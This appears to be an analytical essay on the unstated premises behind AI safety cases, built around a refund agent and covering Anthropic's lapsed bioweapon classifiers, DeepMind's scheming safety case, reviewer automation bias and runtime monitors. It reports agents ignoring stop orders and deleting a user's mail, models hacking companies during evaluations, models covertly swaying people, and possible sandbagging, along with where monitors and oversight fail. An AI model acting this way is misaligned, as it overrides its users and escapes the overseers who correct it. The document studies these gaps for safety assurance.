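Suppose the agent rejects a forged receipt for 900 euros. The developer argues that the retailer was never in danger, because a reviewer would have caught the forgery if the agent had approved the refund. Since the agent rejected the request, no reviewer saw it, and no log can record what a reviewer would have done. The retailer can measure how often its reviewers catch forged receipts, but that rate cannot establish whether they would have caught this one.

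Safety cases contain many premises of this kind, because safeguards exist for events that have mostly not happened. thezvi reads Anthropic as arguing in the August report that it would notice if its models seriously misbehaved, since it monitors their logged transcripts. He doubts this because Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations, so its premise that the tests ran in isolation was false. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), in the US House of Representatives, published a letter about the three incidents, in which models hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge.

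Anthropic found the intrusions only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked what the 141,006 runs in that search covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. The search can support a "yes" only if it covered every run in which a model might have reached the internet.

The retailer also cannot check premises about the future when it has to decide whether to rely on them. P3 may be true today, but it has to stay true until the claim expires, and no observation today could show that an engineer will connect a voucher tool in May. The retailer can find out by waiting, which is good enough if it can undo the damage afterwards, but it may not be able to recover money that the agent has already paid out.

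Anthropic wrote in its report on its safeguards against biological misuse that their effectiveness might change in the future. It promised to monitor whether the report's main points continued to hold.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

A customer claims 950 euros for a damaged sofa by asking the refund agent for five refunds of 190 euros each, for the cushions, the legs and so on. Each refund is below 200 euros, so no reviewer sees it. P1 to P4 all hold, but the developer had assumed, without saying so, that customers don't split a large claim into small ones.

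The retailer could check this in minutes by adding up the refunds for each order. It doesn't, because people ask what would show a premise to be false only after someone has stated it. Omitting a premise is a flaw in how the claim is worded, and once the system is in use, it also means that nobody is responsible for checking it.

### Impossible, forbidden or costly

A check is impossible if nobody could carry it out in time, whatever their access and budget. It is forbidden if someone could carry it out but a law, a contract or a company's rules prevent them. It is merely slow or expensive if the only obstacle is time or money.

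| Premise | What prevents the check |
|---|---|
| The call centre's staff read each request | Forbidden, if the call centre's contract keeps the retailer out |
| The reviews in January took place before payment | Impossible in March, but in January the software could have stored the time at almost no cost |
| Staff eventually read every alert | Impossible, because no finite history settles it |
| A reviewer would have caught the forged receipt | Impossible for that receipt |
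| No engineer will connect another tool before the claim expires | Impossible today, but cheap on each day as it comes |
| Customers do not split large claims | Only that nobody has thought of it. The check is cheap |

Companies can easily mistake an expensive check for an impossible one. Rereading all thousand of a month's large refund requests, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours, or roughly half of one employee's working time. The retailer may reasonably decide not to pay for that, but it is then choosing to leave the premise unchecked.

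The obstacle can also change over time. Keeping a record takes little effort if it is set up before an event, but nobody can create one afterwards, so the retailer should test its premises before it switches the agent on. A prohibition can end when the parties sign a new contract, although there may be good reasons to keep it. For example, customers who insist that Anthropic store none of their data are protecting their own secrets, and a hospital or a bank may have no choice but to insist.

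### Eleven months without a filter

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described in detail a premise that had failed unnoticed. The company uses classifiers, programs that read a conversation and block dangerous answers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), models with this protection went into use in May 2025, but Anthropic ran its human feedback platforms without the classifiers until April 2026. On these platforms, contractors talk to a model and rate its answers.

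About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model, while the rest could only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

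The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the logging, so any traffic that the classifiers would have flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Normally, a lack of flags is some evidence that nobody is misusing a model. With the logging off, it was no evidence at all, because:

P(no flags | misuse) = P(no flags | no misuse) = 1

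Anthropic still had raw transcripts of the conversations, so it could search them later. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people had sent in the affected period and flag harmful biological content.

| Result of the search | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that a person would need weeks of sustained help to make real progress towards a biological weapon.

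That argument is reasonable, but the search is weakest where Anthropic itself identified a gap. An attacker with a red-teaming job would have sent requests that looked like ordinary work, and staff read only about 8% of the flagged red-teaming transcripts. If ten of the 378 transcripts had come from such an attacker, there would have been a more than 40% chance that staff read none of them. Even if they had read one, they might not have been able to tell whether its author was testing the model or wanted the answer. The result also depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed.

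In its February 2026 report, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and named real-time classifiers among the protections for its more capable models. In August it corrected the February rating to low. The search had found no clear misuse, but the February rating had lost part of its support. thezvi thinks the correction suggests there may be further errors. Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating from very low to low in August, which it attributes to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

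The gap involved several of the obstacles to checking. In February, Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so nobody had written down the premise that those platforms were safe. The setting then removed the record of flags. Reconstructing what had happened was difficult but possible because the transcripts survived, but no transcript can show whether the vendors' screening would have stopped an attacker who never applied for a job.

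The premise that the classifiers run on every exchange was easy to check. It is monitorable because it can fail only at a particular instant. In May 2025, an engineer could have sent a harmful test request through one of the platforms and seen that nothing blocked it. Such a test was possible throughout the eleven months, but nobody was monitoring the premise.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned of another failure at its data-labelling vendors, this time from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, so nearly all of the delay was time when Anthropic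 didn't know about the access.

Anthropic concluded from the classifier gap that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It disclosed its failures partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web found, however, that no rival had published a comparable account of its own safeguards.

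## Premises about human oversight

The developer's claim needs a further premise about whether reviewers stop wrong refunds, because P2 does not cover that. "A person will catch it" is too vague to be that premise, because nobody could say what would show it to be false.

### What "a person will catch it" has to specify

An oversight premise has to state who reviews cases, what share they review, how quickly they do it, how likely they are to notice a harmful action, and what power they have to stop it. P2 covers only some of these points.

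| Part | In P2 | What the developer could write |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks | "A person" | A member of the payments team who knows the returns policy |
| Share of cases | Every refund above 200 euros | The same |
| Speed | Before payment | Before payment, at two minutes a request |
| Chance of noticing | Not stated | The reviewers recognise at least 84% of wrong refunds |
| Power to stop | Not stated | The refund tool cannot pay a refund that a reviewer has rejected |

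The 84% follows from the limit of 10,000 euros. Suppose wrong refunds of 200 euros or less cost 8,000 euros a month, and the agent also approves fifty wrong refunds above 200 euros, averaging 250 euros each. Reviewers can miss eight of the fifty, worth 2,000 euros, before the retailer exceeds the limit, so they have to stop the other 42, or 84%.

Let c be the share of harmful actions that someone looks at, d the chance that this person notices the harm, and s the chance that they can then stop it. The share of harmful actions that oversight stops is:

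c × d × s

If reviewers look at 80% of wrong refunds, recognise 90% of those and can stop 95% of the ones they recognise, they stop only about 68% of all wrong refunds. Better training raises the share they recognise, but it does not help with refunds that nobody looks at.

The time available for review limits both c and d. A thousand reviews a month at two minutes each take 33 hours, which one employee can fit in beside other work. Ten thousand take 333 hours, the full working time of two people. If the retailer still allows only 33 hours, each request gets twelve seconds. A reviewer can't compare a receipt with an order in that time, even though P2 could remain true.

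People also switch reviews off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and their users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80, c was zero because the users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

Someone watching an agent may still be unable to stop it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents in which recovery from an error failed, includes agents that finished consequential actions before anyone could reasonably react. With less autonomous agents, intervention most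 often failed because the agent continued after the user objected (25 of 42). Because the study selected for failed recovery, it doesn't show how often agents ignore people, but its incidents do show that an instruction to stop is weaker than a control outside the agent. The refund tool has such a control, which holds large refunds until someone approves them.

### Google DeepMind's premise about ordinary oversight

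In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it had such aims.

According to DeepMind, a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. DeepMind tested the model for both and concluded that it lacked at least one. If H stands for severe harm, T for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is:

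H → (T and A)

not T or not A

Therefore, not H

This argument is logically valid, so any weakness must be in its premises. DeepMind based the need for such stealth on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Default oversight means the checks a company ordinarily applies to its staff. If these checks stop all but the most skilled people, and the company oversees AI at least as closely, a harmful model would have to hide its actions as well as those people do.

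Without that premise, a model might need only awareness to cause severe harm. DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks awareness, and could no longer rely on the stealth tests instead. Nine of its eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether a model notices that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file.

### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument step by step. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield developed with Rushby. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

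DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for the oversight premise. The reviewers found neither in the paper. The closest they found was a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. They call this an intuitive analogy and say it needs three further premises: that ordinary oversight has been sufficient, that companies will watch AI at least as closely as people, and that AI resembles people in the respects that matter for oversight.

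They cite two accidents against the first. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at 2 billion dollars or more, although the estimate they cite is "up to" 2.3 billion pounds. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars. That is about 1,500 orders a second, too many for anyone to review individually.

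The reviewers also made a separate case against relying on human oversight. DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, who can approve or block it, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. The same details are missing from the claim that "a person will catch it".

They add that AI can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can read. Many copies of one model can also fail in the same way at once, which is unlikely with employees. Companies have a commercial reason to check less, and people tend to check less as their trust grows. A model can also mislead its reviewers. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. Finally, a model may help write the software that later monitors AI, so overseers would depend on AI to oversee AI.

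DeepMind had itself named ten of the twenty defeaters on the reviewers' list, including that AI may act faster than its overseers and that companies may oversee AI less strictly than they oversee people. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

The safety case may also have been a research exercise. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro but calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. As research, a clearly stated argument with its weak points marked is useful even if incomplete. If DeepMind did use the case to decide on deployment, it should also have included an estimate of the risk from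 those weak points and an explanation of why that risk was acceptable, and it included neither.

### What accidents show about deliberate harm

Read literally, DeepMind's premise is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a single severe accident refutes it. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above a billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. By the reviewers' figures, the harm from CrowdStrike's update exceeds this threshold, but Knight Capital's loss does not.

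DeepMind's argument depends only on the narrower premise that ordinary oversight stops people who mean to do harm. Accidents are weaker evidence against this premise. A company that releases thousands of updates may let a disastrous one through by bad luck, whereas a saboteur has to know beforehand which change would be disastrous. Companies also deter sabotage with the threat of dismissal and prosecution, which can't prevent an honest mistake.

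But a saboteur could have submitted the same faulty update to the same checks and passed it off as a mistake afterwards. This would have required knowledge of the system but very little stealth. A good record with human employees also depends partly on the threat of dismissal, which may have no effect on a model.

The reviewers mention a closer example only in an appendix. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost 4.9 billion euros on unauthorised trades by its trader Jérôme Kerviel, who had hidden them with fictitious ones. Kerviel wanted to make a profit, but he deceived his overseers deliberately. Whether this counts against DeepMind depends on how skilled he was at hiding. The reviewers say that none of their examples involved covert behaviour at the top human level, but that level is undefined, so DeepMind could reply that Kerviel had reached it. These cases therefore don't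 refute the narrower premise, though it remains unproven.

### How well people notice errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a more direct test of how likely people are to notice an AI's errors. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

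| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI was wrong. The system was simulated, so the figures don't describe any real product, but they show how risky it is to assume that a qualified person will notice an error.

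Automation bias isn't inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that didn't find it used experts doing the kind of work they normally do, and the studies that did find it in such experts had much weaker evidence. A retailer should therefore test its own reviewers on its own refunds, because neither the radiologists nor the online workers are a good guide to how those reviewers will behave.

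Oversight also depends on how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work. If the refund tool lets a reviewer approve with one click but requires a written reason for a rejection, the retailer is discouraging the rejections it relies on.

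Similar problems arise with agents. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action individually, some left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and 35 wrote standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action. The rule-writers chose "ask" in 114 of their 140 rules. They let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60%), including 133 that they personally approved. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions, but still let through roughly 40%. Participants may have been less careful than usual because their own money and messages were not at risk.

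In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes contained a defect the checks did not detect. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed. When the checks missed a defect, participants often missed it too while feeling highly confident, in some cases because they ran only generic checks. So a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence for an oversight premise.

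Attention also declines over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 people reviewing code from the AI agent Copilot. Across all the agents studied, 65% of the reviewers whose rates changed by at least five points became more lenient. Better code could explain some of this, but the reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests that they had got used to approving. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. If the retailer measured the share of errors its reviewers caught in their first week, that figure may be too high by the sixth month.

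### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The retailer can estimate d by adding requests it knows to be wrong to the ordinary queue, without telling the reviewers which they are, and counting how many they reject. Someone has to cancel the planted refunds that reviewers approve, so that no money leaves the account. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag.

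Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 90%, above the required 84%, but with only 50 trials the 95% interval runs from roughly 78% to 97%. At 78%, reviewers would miss eleven of the month's fifty wrong refunds, worth 2,750 euros, and the retailer's total loss would be 10,750 euros. The result therefore supports the premise but does not establish it. If the reviewers caught 180 of 200, the interval would run from about 85% to 94%, all of it above 84%. The retailer could reach 200 trials by planting 50 errors a month for four months.

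The interval accounts only for chance. It applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them, and they may not. Suppose 40 of the 50 planted errors were simple, such as a return after the deadline, and the reviewers caught them all. The other ten were forged receipts, of which the reviewers caught five. The overall rate is still 90%, but if fraudsters switch to forged receipts, the reviewers will stop only about half of the wrong refunds. The retailer should report the rate for each kind of error separately, although ten trials are too few to estimate the rate for forgeries precisely.

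A test that uses planted errors also can't include a kind of error that nobody has thought of. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes a study in which 73 people who use agents rated more severe failures as harder to notice, and failures they had met before as easier. These ratings are opinions, not measured detection rates, but if they are right, a test built from past mistakes will overstate how well reviewers notice new and serious ones.

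People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A test that adds fifty planted errors to fifty real ones doubles the number that reviewers see in a month, so it may make them more alert. The increase in alertness would be larger for an error that happens once a year. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw a wrong rating in nearly a third of the later cases, and might well have missed a larger share if wrong ratings had been rare.

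DeepMind could test its premise similarly by having staff submit harmful changes through the ordinary process and counting how many their colleagues stop. The external reviewers ask for this kind of evidence about how reviewers and monitors perform against an adversary in realistic conditions. Such a test would be far better evidence than an analogy, but it would measure performance only against tricks the testers had invented, and a scheming model might choose others.

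### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop the system in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias.

These duties, together with the deployer's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people, cover who oversees the system and what power they have. The Act sets no general figure for the share of cases to be reviewed, the time for each one or the chance of noticing an error. It requires only that oversight be commensurate with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still have only twelve seconds for each case. In *Automation Bias in the AI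 Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for this bias as divided asymmetrically between developers and deployers. The developer must make awareness possible, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews.

When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, it also relaxed a related requirement that developers and deployers ensure their staff know enough about AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now only have to support the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level.

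Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. If each person catches 90% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99%. But two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake, and then the second check adds little. A retailer that copied the rule would need 67 hours of review a month instead of 33, and a good enough forgery could still fool both reviewers.

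## Making premises checkable

The second retailer cannot see whether its call centre opens each large refund request before the refund is paid. If the reviewers work in the retailer's own refund tool, the tool can record when they open a request, and the retailer can compare that time with the time of payment. The retailer then no longer has to take the call centre's word for this part of P2, but it must rely on the record being complete and its times being right. Every check adds a premise in this way, so a check is worth having only if the new premise is easier to defend than the old one.

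### Monitors attached to the safety case

A runtime assumption monitor is a program that watches a running system for events that would make a premise false. It takes readings from a source such as a sensor or a log and raises an alarm when they break a condition an engineer wrote beforehand. The light sensor in the York guidance's self-driving car is one example.

An alarm is of little use if nobody knows which conclusions depended on the premise. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose recording these dependencies in the GSN diagram. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage site and measures radiation. In the box for each claim that needs monitoring, the diagram's author writes the condition to watch and an identifier that also appears in the monitor's log. When the condition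 fails, the box is marked "Reopened" and the log entry is added to it. An engineer can then see which claim has lost its support and trace the conclusions above it in the diagram.

A second kind of monitor tracks a confidence score for a claim and reopens the claim if the score falls below a set level, such as 0.95. The boxes also contain estimates of the cost of producing the evidence again, so that engineers can decide which claims to repair first after a change.

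For the refund agent, a monitor could compare the agent's permissions with an approved list every minute. If an engineer connected a voucher tool in May, the monitor would reopen the claim about the 10,000 euro limit almost at once, while the accountant might not find an unexplained voucher until the end of the month. But the retailer has to trust whoever wrote the monitor's condition. If an update lets the refund tool itself issue vouchers, P3 becomes false even though the list of permissions hasn't changed.

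A monitor that has stopped working also looks the same as one with nothing to report. In Anthropic's classifier gap, the log failed along with the safeguard. The retailer can guard against this by connecting a harmless but forbidden tool once a week and confirming that the alarm goes off.

Abeywickrama and her or his colleagues' framework is mostly a plan.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the pre-deployment part, a program that recalculates the robot's risks and redraws the argument when a specification changes. They added the monitoring labels by hand and left the monitors for future work, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms the system would raise.

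### Thresholds in UL 4600

Some premises gradually stop being true, without any single event that refutes them. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators to detect this. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of an indicator: "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim". If the measured value fails the comparison, the claim attached to the indicator no longer stands.

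Koopman (2021), the standard's main author, gives examples of indicators for cars, such as how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian and how long it spends too close to the vehicle in front. A car can do both many times without hitting anyone, so these indicators can reveal a false claim before an accident does.

The retailer's indicator for the premise that reviewers read what they approve could be the share of large requests they close within 30 seconds, with a threshold of 5%. If the share reached 9% in June, the retailer could no longer rely on the premise, even if it knew of no wrong refunds.

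The retailer has to choose how long to collect data before each comparison. With thirty large refunds in a day, two quick reviews put the share above 5%. If the true share were 3%, this would happen by chance on about 23% of days, and staff would soon ignore the alarm. Monthly figures are steadier, but the retailer may lose money for weeks before seeing them. The indicator also stops working if reviewers learn about it and leave requests open while they do something else.

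### Hardware evidence of what is running

The safety claim about the refund agent applies to one version of its language model, which runs on the supplier's servers. The supplier could replace the model without telling the retailer. Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which software it has loaded.

As the software loads, protected hardware in the server computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The retailer sends the server a random number, and the hardware signs this number and the hash with a secret key. The retailer checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer and compares the hash with that of the tested version. Because the random number is new each time, the server cannot reuse an old answer.

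The retailer has to trust the manufacturer to have kept the key secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from Intel servers by reading their memory traffic with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the supplier has, and the attestation was supposed to let the retailer avoid relying on the supplier's word.

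Even a genuine report only identifies the software. It doesn't show whether the software is safe, who is using it, or what settings someone changed after it loaded. It could show that the call centre runs the right version of the review software, but not that anyone reads the requests on the screen. A company that has downloaded a model can prove that one server runs it with a content filter and still run a second copy elsewhere without one.

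### METR's assurance checklist

Some premises concern facts that only people inside a company know, so an outsider has to ask the company about them. The company can attest in writing that a premise is true, and an outsider can also audit the premise by examining records or interviewing staff. METR used a written checklist with some auditing when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025.

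The checklist contained assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to answer whether it could confirm each one and explain briefly why. Some of them were:

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Training did not quietly reduce a capability relevant to the risk | The model's test scores would be misleadingly low |
| The model does not do enough hidden computation between visible words to reason about complex behaviour | METR could read the model's reasoning and miss its plans |
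| Training did not directly penalise reasoning about deception or other misaligned behaviour | The model could have learned to leave such thoughts out |
| Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training, and monitoring should have detected it | The model might be doing the same in METR's tests |
| METR had enough access to match the best performance seen inside the company | METR might have tested the model at less than its full ability |
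| Anthropic had shared everything else that researchers would consider essential | METR might not have known what to ask |

METR published the questions but not the answers, and it did not say which assumptions Anthropic confirmed. It did describe one answer that Anthropic changed. Anthropic first reported that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

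That episode shows the main weakness of written attestations, which is that an honest company can be wrong about itself. For several items on the checklist, Anthropic has to say only whether it knows of a problem, and a company that has not looked can truthfully answer no. The follow-up question was more informative than the original answer because someone had to check before answering it.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, and asked to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time of publication, it had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check because, if one in five of the relevant employees knew of a problem, a randomly chosen interviewee would be unaware of it 80% of the time. METR would need fourteen random interviews to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%, but its interviewees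 were to come partly from volunteers.

METR had first used such a checklist earlier that summer, for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Lucas Sato explained in an online comment that METR had redacted some details and the specific wording of that checklist, and said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

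For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers beside the assumptions they supported. One assumption was that OpenAI did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them. Readers can at least see what the assessment depends on, which they could not do with Anthropic's unpublished answers.

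METR has since extended the method. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and OpenAI updated its answers to that report's questionnaire when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR (2026) says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

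The retailer can ask for more than METR could, because it is paying the call centre. It could require the manager to sign a monthly statement that staff reviewed every large refund, and reserve the right to inspect the records at short notice. The manager would then have a reason to check before signing.

### From "every refund" to a rate

P2 requires a review of every refund above 200 euros, so a single missed review makes it false. Suppose the reviewers miss only 0.5% of these refunds. The chance that they review all 1,000 in a month is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. P2 would be false almost every month, so the developer's claim would be of no use to the retailer.

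The developer can restate the premise as "reviewers review at least 99.5% of refunds above 200 euros". Because this premise is weaker, a claim that relies on it is stronger, and the developer has to argue for the claim again. In the earlier example, the agent approves fifty wrong large refunds a month and reviewers have to stop 42 of them. If missed reviews are spread evenly, reviewers must recognise 84.4% of the wrong refunds they see instead of 84%. But if fraudsters have found the gap and all five unreviewed refunds are wrong, reviewers must stop 42 of the other 45, or 93%.

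A rate has the advantage that a sample can support it. If software records when reviewers open each request, it can check all 1,000 at no extra cost. But suppose the retailer wants to know whether reviewers compared the receipt with the order, and someone has to watch a screen recording to find out. Let p be the share of refunds without a proper review. If the retailer checks n refunds at random, the chance that it finds no missed review is:

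(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5% or more, this chance is at most 0.995ⁿ. To support a miss rate below 0.5% with confidence C, the retailer needs enough clean checks to make 0.995ⁿ no greater than 1 − C:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(0.995)

For 95% confidence, the formula gives 597.6, so the retailer needs 598 checks with no misses. For 99.5% confidence, it needs 1,058. At five minutes per check, that is about 50 hours for 95% confidence and 88 hours for 99.5%. A plan that allows one miss needs 947 checks at 95% confidence, and the retailer has to choose the plan before it sees the results.

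The 95% means that if reviewers missed 0.5% or more, a sample this clean would turn up at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the premise is true, which would also depend on what the retailer knew beforehand.

The figure of 598 applies to the reviewers' underlying rate, which the retailer needs for any claim about later months. For a claim about only the 1,000 refunds of one past month, 450 clean checks are enough to support "fewer than five missed" at 95% confidence, because each check leaves fewer refunds that could contain a miss.

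The rate also ignores the size of refunds. Wrong refunds of 200 euros or less already cost the retailer 8,000 euros a month, so one unreviewed wrong refund of 3,000 euros would put it over the limit. The retailer could check every refund above 1,000 euros and sample the rest.

### Random samples and stable conditions

The formula assumes that every refund is equally likely to be sampled, that the checks are independent, and that the miss rate stays the same. Suppose the day shift reviews every large refund, while the night shift handles 10% of them and fails to review one in twenty of those. The overall miss rate is 0.5%, but an auditor who samples only day-shift refunds will find that all 598 were reviewed. To support a rate below 0.5% for the night shift alone, the auditor would need 598 refunds from that shift. The night shift handles 100 a month, so this would take six months, and the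 developer's claim would have expired by then.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) write that treating failures as independent trials with a single failure rate is "rarely adequate" for machine learning components whose performance depends on context. A camera system, for instance, fails more often in heavy rain. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rainy, windy nights, estimate performance in each, and combine the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

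The method also gives each situation an uncertainty of W / (r + W), where r is the number of observations and W is a starting weight, usually 2 when there are two possible outcomes. With 8 observations the uncertainty is 20%, and with 198 it is 1%. An engineer can therefore see which situations lack data, which an overall average would hide. The method still depends on the premise that performance is roughly constant within each situation. That is easier to believe of the night shift than of the whole month, but it would be false if one night reviewer read everything and another read nothing.

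### The effect observability assumption

A check also depends on observing the relevant events. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) states this as a formal assumption. The paper considers an agent that looks for weaknesses in a client's websites. Its contract lists the sites it may test, the actions it may take, its budget and where it may send its findings. A monitor between the agent and the outside world allows an action only if the contract permits it, given everything the agent has done so far.

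In their example, the agent may send up to 10,000 read-only requests to the client's sites. When one site redirects the agent to another company's domain, the monitor blocks the next request. When the agent follows a malicious page's instructions to send its findings to an outside address, the monitor blocks that request too, and it needs no information about why the agent made it.

The proof is a short induction, like the one for Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock. The monitor allows an action only if the contract still holds afterwards, so the contract always holds, even if the agent is hostile. The operator therefore no longer needs the premise that the agent behaves well.

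In its place, the operator needs the Effect Observability Assumption, that every relevant effect passes through the monitor before it happens. David and colleagues spell out what an operator must show:

- The monitor receives a correct description of every relevant effect.
- Each effect reaches the monitor before it happens, and cannot happen if the monitor refuses it.
- The description includes every disclosure of information that the contract is meant to control.

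Lean checked the theorem, but it cannot check any of these points about a real deployment. The first is difficult because web traffic is usually encrypted. A monitor in the server's operating system can detect that the agent has connected to a website, but not whether an encrypted request reads or changes data. The operator has to place the monitor where it can read the request before it is encrypted.

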